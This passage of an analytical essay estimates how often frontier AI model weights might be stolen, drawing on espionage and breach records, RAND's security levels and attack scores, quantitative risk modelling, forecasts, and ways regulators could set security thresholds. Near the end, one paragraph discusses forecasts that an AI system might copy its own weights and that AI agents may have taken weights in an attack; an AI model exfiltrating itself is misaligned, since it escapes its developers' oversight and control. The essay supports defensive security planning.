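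Only about 28% of the poll's respondents rated their own ability to detect and respond to state intruders as mature. The state groups most active against defence companies imitate the tools that IT staff use, so their activity looks like routine work. If companies with mature detection notice 80% of state intrusions and the others notice 10%, both invented figures, the average company notices about 30%. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, told contractors, "There are likely adversaries in your network, and you probably don't know it."

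### When one attack hits hundreds of victims

The supply-chain attack on SolarWinds shows why averages are unreliable here. SolarWinds makes software that many large organisations use to manage their networks. Starting in 2019, hackers believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor in its software updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the compromised updates. The hackers then chose more than 200 of them to break into further, controlling each intrusion by hand. Nevo says the hackers had about 14 months of access before anyone caught them.

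The average intrusion rate across all 18,000 customers is the wrong rate for a frontier AI developer, which would surely be among the customers that Russia cared about. Dividing 200 serious intrusions by 18,000 customers gives a 1.1% chance, which is far too low for that group. If, to take an invented figure, only 400 customers held anything worth the trouble, and the hackers picked their 200 from among those, each of the 400 had a 50% chance of a serious intrusion and the other 17,600 had none.

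Because of attacks like this, the number of victims per attack has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. If nine attacks have one victim each and the tenth has 200, the average is about 21 victims, though the typical attack has one. If the record ended before the tenth attack, the average would be one. Most years of data on company breaches probably resemble the first nine attacks, so they are of little use for estimating how often a state gets into many well-defended companies at once.

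### The targets that states most wanted

Averages over ordinary companies are also a poor guide to organisations that foreign governments have specifically tried to enter. The 2007 cases below come from the *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) by CSIS, a Washington research institute.

| When | Target | Suspected attacker | What the intruders took |
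|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | Department of Homeland Security, through a contractor | Hackers using servers in China | Unclassified information |
| December 2007 | Oak Ridge and Los Alamos laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration | Chinese hackers | Information of an unspecified kind |
| From 2019 | More than 200 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco, the security firm FireEye, the Pentagon and NATO | Russia's foreign intelligence service | Very large amounts of data, much of it still unidentified |
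| From November 2023 | Microsoft | Hackers working for the Russian state | Senior staff's email |

Some of these victims had far more security experience than any AI developer. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, and FireEye's business was catching hackers. An AI company with a few years of serious security work could not reasonably assume that it could keep the same attackers out of its ordinary network.

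None of these accounts describes intruders getting beyond the ordinary network to the isolated networks where governments keep their most sensitive secrets. Insiders, however, have taken secrets from such networks. Chelsea Manning took material from a secret network, and Edward Snowden took even more closely held material from the National Security Agency. According to Shlegeris, Snowden got colleagues to give him their passwords by saying he needed them for his work. Isolating the weights from the internet would therefore protect them more against hackers than against employees, and a company that does it should expect a larger share of its remaining risk to come from insiders.

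Isolation can also fail against hackers, because someone may carry malicious software inside. Nevo says people regularly plug in USB sticks that an attacker has left in a car park, and that this has happened at several American nuclear sites.

### Why famous breaches are a poor guide

The table of targets shows that states can break into very well-defended places. It can't show how often they succeed, because it includes only organisations that were breached. Microsoft appears twice in about five years, but this would suggest a rate of 40% a year only if Microsoft had been picked beforehand. A list of the organisations that kept everyone out would be just as informative, but nobody compiles one.

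A long list of famous breaches is compatible with a low breach rate. If a major power wants to break into 200 organisations, and each has a 1% chance of a known breach per year, 20 years will produce about 40 famous cases, enough to convince most readers that no organisation is safe.

The criteria for including incidents in a database can also distort estimates of how often breaches happen. Shostack, in *Lesson-learning workstream*, describes several public databases of cyber incidents. CSIS maintains one that focuses on attacks on government agencies, defence and high-tech companies, and on economic crimes with losses above a million dollars. High-tech companies will look like frequent victims in this database because it focuses on them. Another database collects breaches that companies reported to state attorneys general and the health department, and a third tracks public companies' filings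 with the stock-market regulator. A theft of weights from a privately held developer could easily be missing from both.

Secrecy has the opposite effect, because the most skilful hackers and spies are the hardest to catch. Nowrasteh thinks many people who spy for China are experts in their professions but amateurs at espionage, and that they get caught through amateurish mistakes. If so, we can learn more from the recorded cases about careless spies than about the ones a developer should worry about most.

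One way to reduce the bias is to choose the targets before looking at who was breached. The 15 US cabinet departments can serve as such a group. Nevo names five of them among the SolarWinds victims: Commerce, Treasury, State, Homeland Security and Defense. The 2007 cases add a second breach of Homeland Security and one of Energy, which runs the nuclear laboratories. That makes seven breaches in about 390 department-years between 2000 and 2025, or nearly 2% per department per year.

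This estimate is a minimum, because it uses only three incidents and a proper search would find more. Five of the seven breaches also came from one campaign, so they are much weaker evidence than seven separate ones. The estimate is still a better starting point than the famous cases alone, because its denominator includes the ten departments without a breach in the SolarWinds list.

### Rates by route

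The table converts the insider rates to a yearly chance for a developer with 5,000 staff. It leaves the other rates in their original units, because the frequency of approaches to contractors or breaches at government departments has no known relationship to headcount. None of the rates in the table measures theft of model weights.

| Route and event | Rate | Yearly chance with 5,000 staff | Quality of the evidence |
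|---|---|---|---|
| Insider: someone with a clearance begins spying and is later exposed (Herbig) | 0.28–0.47 per million person-years | 0.14–0.24% | Good list of cases, but an assumed denominator before 2010 and no undiscovered spies |
| Insider: the same, with a Top Secret clearance | 0.74 per million person-years | 0.37% | As above, with a denominator from a single year |
| Insider: someone spies on an American company (Nowrasteh) | About 8 people a year nationwide | 0.04–4% | Good list of cases, but a guessed denominator |
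| Insider: someone takes secrets from a frontier developer | 1 in 19 developer-years | About 5% (range 1–19%) | Direct evidence, but only one case |
| Approach: foreigners seek a contractor's technology (ExecutiveGov) | 0.29 per company-year | Not converted | Large count, mostly of approaches with unknown results |
| Accident: a contractor breaks rules on classified information (Collins) | 0.08 per company-year | Not converted | Official count, mostly of data spills |
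| Intrusion: a supply-chain compromise (Help Net Security) | About 25% of respondents a year | Not converted | Weak, from a vendor's poll at its own event |
| Intrusion: a foreign state breaches a cabinet department | At least 2% per department-year | Not converted | Targets fixed beforehand, but only three incidents |

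## Adjusting borrowed rates to an AI developer

An analyst can't add up rates from other fields directly, because some count accidents, others count crimes, and their units range from laboratory-years to person-years. The analyst can instead split an AI developer's risk by attacker and use each borrowed rate only for the part of the calculation it applies to.

### Choosing and weighting reference classes

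Each available reference class resembles an AI developer in only some respects. The ideal one would be a group of organisations that each hold one very valuable file, are targeted by foreign spies, and keep an honest count of thefts, but no such group exists. Pathogen laboratories help estimate accidental exposure and should get no weight in an estimate of deliberate theft. Mock attacks at nuclear plants are evidence only about the chance that an attack succeeds. Espionage cases are evidence only about insiders, and intrusions into government departments are evidence only about how often states get into an office network.

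When two reference classes could inform the same input, the analyst has to decide how much weight to give each. For example, AI staff might resemble people with Top Secret clearances, of whom about 0.74 per million begin spying each year and are later exposed, or employees of companies whose secrets foreign governments want, for whom the rate would be 8 per million if there were a million such employees. Weighting the two classes equally gives 4.4 per million.

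The AI developers' own record, one insider case in an estimated 95,000 person-years, can then change the weight given to each class. The chance of exactly one case is 6.6% at the lower rate and 36% at the higher one, so the class with the higher rate ends up with 84% of the weight, and the average rises to 6.9 per million. This single case raises the estimate by more than half, so a second case, or a decision that the first doesn't count, would change it again.

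### Attempts multiplied by the chance of success

For each kind of attacker, the expected number of thefts a year is the number of serious attempts multiplied by the chance that one succeeds. That chance depends on the developer's security level. If nₐ is the number of attempts a year by attacker a, and pₐ(s) is the chance that one succeeds at security level s, the yearly rate of theft is

λ(s) = Σ nₐ × pₐ(s),

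where Σ means adding up the products for all attackers. For insiders, n is the number of staff and p is the chance that any one of them takes the weights in a given year.

The table works through an invented developer at SL3 and then at SL4.

| Attacker | Attempts or people | Success at SL3 | Thefts a year at SL3 | Success at SL4 | Thefts a year at SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state | 0.5 campaigns a year | 20% | 0.10 | 5% | 0.025 |
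| Criminal groups | 5 campaigns a year | 0.2% | 0.01 | 0.02% | 0.001 |
| Insiders | 3,000 staff | 1 in 100,000 a year | 0.03 | 1 in 300,000 a year | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.14 | | 0.036 |

The total is 14% a year at SL3 and 3.6% at SL4. The chance of at least one theft in a year is slightly lower, at 13.1% and 3.5%. Moving from SL3 to SL4 lowers the total by 10.4 percentage points, 7.5 of which come from stopping the state attacker more often.

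These inputs are invented, but they have some basis in evidence. RAND cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. If another state ran as many and divided 1% of them evenly among five frontier developers, each developer would face about 0.46 a year. The insider rate of 10 per million is a little above the 6.9 per million calculated earlier. It is probably inflated by the inclusion of spies who took something less than a company's most valuable file, as most of those behind the borrowed rates did. But those rates also leave out spies nobody caught, which probably biases the estimate downward.

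The public record offers a rough check on the total. At 0.14 thefts per developer-year, we would expect 2.7 thefts in the 19 developer-years counted since 2023, and the chance of none would be only 7%. If the public hears of 30% of thefts, the chance of hearing of none is 45%. No thefts are publicly known, so either the example's rate is too high for those years or some thefts have stayed hidden.

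### Which inputs matter

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time at SL3, with the others held fixed. The low and high values are again invented, and are further apart where the evidence is weaker.

| Input | Example | Low value | Total thefts a year | High value | Total thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State campaigns a year | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.64 |
| State success | 20% | 5% | 0.07 | 60% | 0.34 |
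| Criminal campaigns a year | 5 | 1 | 0.13 | 20 | 0.17 |
| Criminal success | 0.2% | 0.02% | 0.13 | 2% | 0.23 |
| Number of staff | 3,000 | 300 | 0.11 | 10,000 | 0.21 |
| Yearly insider rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.41 |

Only the two state inputs can bring the total below 10%, because the state alone contributes that much. If a company cut its staff by 90% and changed nothing else, the total would still be 11%. The number of state campaigns and the insider rate can raise the total the most, and outsiders have little evidence about either.

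Some forecasters think insiders are far more common than the example assumes. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes that about 0.5% of the leading American developer's privileged staff were leaking secrets to China in late 2024, rising to 1% two years later. Dean considers the starting figure roughly consistent with the share of spies among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. The 0.5% is the share compromised at one moment, so if each spy lasts five years, 0.1% of these staff would begin spying each year, which is 100 times the rate in the example.

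Dean's figure can't be the rate of weight theft. It would mean three thefts a year at a company with 3,000 staff, or 57 over 19 developer-years. Even if the public heard of only one theft in ten, the chance of hearing of none would be 0.3%. The figure is for people who leak research secrets, and such a spy could work at a developer without ever having access to the weights.

The example also treats all state campaigns alike. SL4 is meant to stop a state's standard operations, but a top-priority operation is much harder to defeat. If one campaign in ten were top-priority and had a 50% chance of success at either level, the total risk would be 15.5% at SL3 and 5.9% at SL4. The upgrade would cut the risk by a factor of 2.6, compared with 3.9 in the original example.

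### RAND's scores for 38 kinds of attack

An analyst who wants evidence for the success rates will probably start with RAND's report on securing weights, which scores 38 ways of attacking for each of its five grades of attacker. The 38 fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing existing credentials
- undermining the access-control system
- getting round the main security system altogether
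- attacks specific to AI
- reaching isolated data or networks
- physical access
- the supply chain
- recruiting or pressuring people

The scores run from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility).

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. Experts first gave their own estimates of feasibility, then commented on RAND's draft scores, and finally discussed them in face-to-face workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and some gave ranges or verbal opinions, so RAND describes the scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than mathematical averages. It disregarded an opinion only when the evidence contradicted it, for instance when an expert called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

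A score is a rough likelihood that one operation would succeed with that attack. It accounts for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company at SL1. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other attacks were needed to obtain them.

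The scores can't go straight into the formula, which needs the chance that a whole campaign succeeds against a company at SL3 or SL4. Each score covers only one part of a campaign against a weaker company. RAND also didn't attach a percentage to each score, so a 3 doesn't mean 60%. Finally, the scores don't measure how often attackers try each attack. AI developers may face weekly attempts at an attack that scores 2 and none at one that scores 5.

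The scores are more useful for deciding which defences belong at which level. Eight of the 38 attacks score 1 for the three lower grades of attacker and higher for at least one of the top two. A company has to defend against those eight if it wants to stop states, but not if it wants to stop only criminals and insiders. RAND used the same rule to build its benchmarks, placing each measure at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the attack that the measure prevents.

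Experts agreed fairly well about digital attacks and less capable attackers, but their answers varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human recruits and what states can do. The success rate for the state is therefore the most disputed of the three, and it also has the largest effect on the total. RAND suspects that the published scores are, if anything, too low, because many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

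### Building an estimate from parts

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has published the most developed method for combining such judgements. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, apply it to criminals and states that use AI to attack other organisations. Their equation has the same structure as the formula above, with the harm from each success as an additional factor. It has six steps:

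1. Choose scenarios. The team combined types of attacker, target and method, which could give 560 combinations, and looked for a small set that represents the main risks.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attempt succeeds, and the harm.
3. Estimate each of these without any help from AI, using base rates and past cases, and have an expert review the results.
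4. Choose indicators of what AI models can do, such as scores on standard hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if the attackers had a model of a given ability.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every input from the experts' ranges and works out the total each time.

The second step shows where a figure like 20% could come from. Suppose a state has two independent routes into a developer's network, with chances of success of 30% and 20%. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If the state then has a 60% chance of reaching the machines that hold the weights and a 75% chance of getting a copy out unnoticed, the whole campaign's chance of success is 0.44 × 0.6 × 0.75, or about 20%. A hardware cap on outgoing data, one of RAND's measures for SL4, makes the last stage harder. Lowering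 the chance of success at that stage from 75% to 19% would lower the campaign's to about 5%, even if the intruders got into the network as easily as before.

The sixth step matters because the extremes rarely coincide. If the number of state campaigns is uncertain by a factor of five either way, and their success rate by a factor of three, multiplying the two highest values gives 1.5 thefts a year, 15 times the central estimate of 0.10. If the two uncertainties are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product is narrower, from 0.014 to 0.70. The average is 0.20, twice the central estimate, because a few very high values raise it. A developer that uses its best guess for each input in the formula will therefore tend to underestimate the expected number of thefts.

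*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), from the nonprofit research organisation GovAI, used a similar approach to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. No such attack is on record, so Righetti split the event into six quantities, including how many people have the skills, how many of them would try in a given year, and how likely an attack is to spread. For stages with no history of their own, Righetti used reference classes from other domains, along with case studies and interviews.

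The result was 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. It rose to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) on the assumption that AI systems had crossed two specified levels of ability. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, then reviewed the work and gave their own figures, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. These are close to Righetti's figures, although seeing those first may have influenced the reviewers.

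Weight theft is better suited to this treatment. It has no confirmed case either, but most of its stages do. Employees have betrayed their employers and states have broken into well-defended networks, so an analyst can look for a rate at each stage. The resulting estimate will probably still be wide, since the top of Righetti's range is 70 times the bottom despite the work that went into it.

### What forecasters have said about weight theft

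Forecasters have instead mostly predicted whether any developer will lose its weights by some date. According to Dean, 21 of 27 respondents at an AI security workshop in November 2024 agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, and two disagreed.

This is less pessimistic than it sounds. Anyone who puts the chance above 50% can agree with the statement, and a rate of only 2.8% per developer-year gives a 50% chance of at least one success across five companies over five years. The state in the worked example, at 10% per developer-year, would have a 92% chance over the same period. The respondents had also chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so they may worry more than most experts.

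In late 2024, *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, recorded a median forecast of a 65% chance that the weights of any frontier developer's AI system would be stolen or leaked before 2030. Only six people had answered. With the same five companies and five years, 65% is equivalent to 4.2% per developer-year. But such a question can normally resolve "yes" only if the loss becomes known. If 30% of losses become known, the underlying rate would be 14%, the same as the example's total. The match is a coincidence, but a 4% forecast for known losses can be consistent with a 14% estimate for all losses.

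There is little evidence of how good such forecasts are. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance that one particular model would be leaked or stolen by hackers by the start of 2023. It wasn't, but this is weak evidence of their accuracy, because forecasters who give an event a 1% chance are nearly always right that it won't happen. About two months after the deadline, somebody posted the weights of another model, Meta's LLaMA, online.

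Forecasters have also tried to quantify RAND's security levels. One reading of SL5 is that a top-priority Chinese effort would have a 10% to 20% chance of stealing the weights within two years, or 5% to 11% in each year of the effort. Dean reads each level as a 95% chance of withstanding an attempt to steal the weights in under two months by the kind of attacker that level is meant to stop. If the attacker tried again every two months, and each attempt independently had the same 5% chance of success, the chance that the weights would not be stolen in two years would be 0.95¹², or 54%.

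So two careful readers of the same definition can differ by more than a factor of two on the chance of theft, mostly because they chose different periods. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves the matter open, since it keeps RAND's wording about what a system "could plausibly thwart". Some security professionals think that no set of measures would give a file in daily use 80% protection for two years, and that no company would accept the isolation needed even to try.

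### Objections and replies

The formula treats the number of attempts as fixed, but real attackers respond to defences. Suppose a state runs 2.5 campaigns a year, spread evenly over five developers at SL3, and can expect 0.5 successes a year. If one developer moves to SL4 and the state keeps its campaigns spread evenly, the expected total falls to 0.425. If the state instead directs all 2.5 campaigns at the other four, the total stays at 0.5. The upgraded developer is then much safer and each of the others is at slightly higher risk, so the upgrade doesn't help a government that is concerned about theft from any of the five.

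Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. For the developer in the example, a state would have to respond to SL4 by mounting about 2.6 campaigns a year, five times as many as before, to bring the total back to 14%. If the state recruited employees instead, the insider rate would have to rise elevenfold. A determined state might manage either, but a small increase would not cancel the benefit of SL4.

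Interest in the weights also rises as models improve, which the formula can include by letting the number of campaigns grow. If state campaigns double every year and nothing else changes, the developer at SL4 is back to a 14% yearly risk after about 2.4 years. At SL3, the risk by then would be above 50%. The upgrade is still worth having, but a security level based on this year's attackers will soon be too low.

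AI changes both attack and defence. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the six steps to nine kinds of cyber attack and found that the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of them. The increase came from the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage, and no single factor dominated. AI didn't consistently favour weak attackers over strong ones. Models have since become better at breaking into systems, as the bug-bounty cases of 2026 showed, so these estimates are probably too low.

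In the worked example, criminal groups look unimportant only because they almost always fail. If AI tools raised their success rate at SL3 from 0.2% to 5%, their contribution would rise from 0.01 to 0.25 thefts a year, going from the smallest of the three terms to the largest, and the total would rise from 0.14 to 0.38. Defenders have the same tools, and if automated monitoring halved the state's chance of success, the original total would fall from 0.14 to 0.09. Dean tentatively expects the balance to favour defence during 2028, after a period in which attackers do well.

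The formula may also need a term for an AI system that copies its own weights. Dean's forecast, which assumes very rapid progress, gives the leading developer's best model a less than 1% chance of success at the end of 2026 and a 30% chance a year later. On Metaculus, 14 forecasters gave a 7% chance that somebody would confirm, before 2027, that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack had already taken weights from OpenAI. As with other agent incidents, an analyst should estimate this term separately from the three human ones.

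The most serious objection is that the experts may be guessing. Murray, Barrett and colleagues ran a small test of this. They sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and the reviewer objected to all three. So an expert can recognise a badly wrong estimate for a familiar kind of attack. The test doesn't show that the other nine were right, and one reviewer is a very small sample.

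Splitting a risk into many small questions doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Murray, Barrett and colleagues point out that an expert who judges a whole stage of an attack can use what they know about how such stages usually turn out, whereas a detailed breakdown will miss some routes. Experts may also each picture a different way of carrying out a narrow step, and their combined answers can then describe an attack that makes no sense as a whole. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism even though they used similar models. The similar structure didn't settle their dispute, but a reader can compare their inputs one by one to find where they differ.

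In the companion study, nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers at this stage. The example here has the same weakness, because its total depends most on the number of state campaigns. A developer can get some of the success rates from break-in tests, but it can't measure how many campaigns a foreign state is planning, and the intelligence agencies that might know have not published a figure.

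## From an estimated rate to a security threshold

A developer that has estimated its yearly rate of weight theft still needs a rule for choosing a security level. It can compare the cost of an upgrade with the loss the upgrade prevents, set a limit on how often a catastrophe may happen, or name an attacker it must withstand. The same company may choose a different level depending on which rule it uses. The examples below use the invented developer from the previous section, which expects 0.14 thefts a year at SL3 and 0.036 at SL4.

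### Weighing cost against loss

In a cost-benefit analysis, an upgrade is worth buying if the fall in the yearly theft rate, multiplied by the loss from a theft, exceeds the upgrade's yearly cost. Suppose SL4 costs $500 million a year more than SL3. The theft rate falls by 0.104, so the upgrade is worth buying if a theft would cost more than $500 million / 0.104, or about $4.8 billion. If only the first theft in a year does any damage, the break-even loss is $5.2 billion.

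The loss in this calculation is an average, and rare disasters can account for most of it. Suppose every theft costs the developer $1 billion in lost business, and one theft in 100 also causes a disaster that costs other people $1 trillion. The average loss is $11 billion, so the upgrade is worth its cost, although 99% of thefts would cost far less than $4.8 billion. If only one theft in 1,000 caused a disaster, the average would be $2 billion and the upgrade wouldn't be worth its cost. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and they advise modelling those events separately.

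Most of that loss falls on others. The developer itself loses $1 billion per theft, so the $500 million upgrade saves it only $104 million a year. For society as a whole, it prevents about $1.1 billion of expected harm a year. Making the developer liable for the disaster would close only part of this gap, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

Jeffrey Ladish, who once worked on Anthropic's security team, made a similar point in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He thought companies had enough incentive to reach SL3, and in some cases SL4, but not SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that the figure was rough. For a hypothetical company that spends $30 billion a year, that would be $10 billion. If SL5 lowered the theft rate from 3.6% to 0.6%, the spending would be worthwhile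 only if a theft cost more than $333 billion. A company that paid for SL5 would fall behind rivals that didn't, which is why Ladish called it a tragedy of the commons. Requiring SL5 of every developer would remove that disadvantage, at least among the companies covered.

Cost-benefit analysis is also hard to apply to things that have no price. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider it a poor fit for safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles public goods poorly. This problem affects estimates of the costs of security as well as the losses from breaches. If SL4 slows research, the public may wait longer for new medicines, and the developer's accounts won't include that delay.

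### Setting a tolerable rate

A regulator can instead decide what yearly rate of catastrophe it would accept and divide that by the chance that a theft leads to one. The result is the highest acceptable theft rate. If the regulator accepts a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year and a theft has a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, a developer's theft rate can be at most 1% a year, which neither SL3 nor SL4 meets. If the chance is 0.1%, the limit is 10% a year, which SL4 meets and SL3 does not.

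The decision therefore depends on whether a theft has a 1% or a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and nobody has data on this. The chance also varies with the thief. Suppose it is 0.1% for states, which mostly want to catch up with their rivals, and 2% for criminals and disloyal employees, who sell to anyone who pays. At SL3, states would then commit 71% of the thefts but cause only 11% of the catastrophes. A developer that cared only about catastrophes would prioritize defending against criminals and insiders, even though they commit fewer thefts.

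The chance also depends on what the thief could get elsewhere. If anyone can download a similar model, stealing this one adds little danger. When AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, generally prefer to count only the increase in risk. They also point out that if companies take their competitors' future models into account, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to. A developer at SL3 could similarly claim that its weak security makes no difference because a thief would otherwise steal from a competitor, but if all five developers said this, none of them would upgrade.

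The limit also has to specify whose risk it covers. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers, including explosive debris. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total. If five AI developers equally share a limit of 1 in 10,000, each gets 1 in 50,000. If a theft has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the allowed theft rate falls from 10% to 2%, and SL4 no longer meets it.

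### Where such limits come from

The figure of 1 in 10,000 has a precedent in nuclear power. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, requires evidence that a reactor design would have a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. In aviation, the limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one per billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts this to one per 114,155 plane-years.

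Koessler and colleagues found that regulators arrive at such numbers in three main ways. Some look at risks that people already accept, such as those of driving, or that society accepts from a competing technology, as the NRC did when it compared nuclear power with coal. A few do a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators, for example, used aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, measuring benefits by airline revenue. Most regulators appear to have copied the limits of another industry or country. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year, but if they copied that number from one another, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right.

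Safety limits vary much more for disasters. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the risk becomes unacceptable at a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 under British rules on transporting dangerous substances, and at 1 in a billion under Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. If 1% of weight thefts led to a disaster of this size, the British limit would allow one theft per 100 developer-years and the Swiss limit one per ten million. No developer could show that it met the Swiss limit. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times rarer.

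A limit on individual risk would be nearly useless for model weights, because a rare catastrophe can kill many people while adding little to each person's yearly risk. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces the distinction between individual and societal risk to Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. A catastrophe that killed a million people once every 10,000 years would add only about 1 in 80 million to the average person's yearly risk of death. That is 80 times below the usual limit for individuals, but hardly any government would accept such a catastrophe at that rate.

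Many industries set two limits on risk. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, the operator has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The principle goes back to a British law of 1974.

The British transport limits treat a yearly chance below one in a million as acceptable. If 0.1% of thefts lead to catastrophe, a developer at SL4 has a yearly risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 28,000. That is between the two limits, so the developer would have to keep looking for improvements. If another measure cost $100 million a year and prevented $40 million of expected harm, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP, the developer would have to adopt it unless a ratio of 2.5 to 1 counts as gross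 disproportion. Critics call the principle vague and say it makes companies too cautious, while supporters value the constant pressure to improve.

### Naming an attacker

Nuclear regulators avoid estimating how often attacks happen by describing an attacker that every site must defeat. Under an equivalent rule for AI, any developer whose model has a certain capability might have to withstand OC4 attackers, which means reaching SL4. Ladish reasoned this way when he argued for SL5. He expected the leading states to treat the top AI companies as high-priority targets, and he didn't estimate how many operations those states would mount. He thought SL4 might be enough for a company that was number 400 on China's list of targets.

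A rule like this doesn't require an estimate of the number of state campaigns, the most uncertain input in the theft rate. Inspectors can check the required measures or hire a team to simulate a weaker attacker.

However, the rule provides no estimate of how much theft will remain. Suppose two developers at SL4 each have a 5% chance of losing their weights in a state campaign. One faces a campaign every two years, and the other faces five a year. Both comply, but the second should expect ten times as many thefts by states. The rule also provides no way to judge whether the money would do more good elsewhere, for example in preparing for a pandemic.

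A regulator that requires protection against OC4 but not OC5 assumes that stronger protection isn't justified because OC5 operations are too rare or too expensive to stop. The regulator can use an estimated rate to test that assumption. In an earlier variant of the example, one state campaign in ten was a top-priority operation with a 50% chance of success. At SL4, these operations caused 0.025 thefts a year, slightly more than all the other state campaigns combined.

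### Should a number bind?

Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions about AI but not yet determine them. They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is more reliable than estimating a risk. A company that crossed a risk threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, or test the model more thoroughly, but it would not automatically have to stop the work.

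Proponents of numerical risk limits argue that they help keep companies honest. A company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risk acceptable, so it helps to set the limit beforehand. Numbers also let companies compare different dangers. Without them, a company might hold biological risks to 1 in 10,000 and cyber risks to 1 in 100 without noticing the difference. And a limit on risk leaves companies free to find cheaper ways of meeting it, so it won't go out of date as quickly as a list of required measures.

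The main argument against using risk estimates to determine decisions is that the estimates are so poor, partly because companies know their own systems while governments know more about the attackers. A binding limit also creates an incentive to produce low estimates, and the thousandfold fall in the Kansas laboratory's estimated risk shows how much room there can be to steer them. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate different steps, which would make it harder for anyone to steer the overall estimate.

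Later papers mostly argue for greater use of numbers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* argues that limits should eventually be fully quantitative, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose using numbers where the estimates are good enough and detailed scenarios where the error bars are too wide. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate for numbers because existing systems already record many attacks and minor harms will probably come before major ones. Weight theft fits this description only partly, because companies can keep thefts quiet and the first publicly known theft could involve the world's most capable model.

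Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts about such limits in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and that governments should be able to enforce it. They also agreed that reliable ways to estimate risk are lacking and that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a limit. Some doubted that thresholds were the right tool, although the survey didn't ask about this directly. The literature comes from a fairly small group of researchers (Schuett also co-wrote the 2024 paper and *Risk Tiers*), so the agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it looks.

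Two other papers suggest tests for a useful threshold. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that a number means little unless crossing it leads to a definite action. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for thresholds so specific that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. A limit on the theft rate can easily pass the first test, but at present it fails the second. For the same company at SL3, an analyst who assumes 0.1 state campaigns a year would estimate 0.06 thefts a year, while one who assumes three campaigns would estimate 0.64. Under a limit of 10%, the company would pass only on the first estimate.

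It therefore makes more sense for the regulator to use the number as a guide and require the company to meet a security level. An inspector can check whether hardware limits the flow of data out of a building, but can't check whether 3.6% is the right theft rate. Koessler and colleagues recommend something similar, but without security levels. This approach gives up some of the flexibility that made numbers attractive, because a company that found a cheaper way to prevent theft would get no credit for it unless the regulator accepted equivalent measures.

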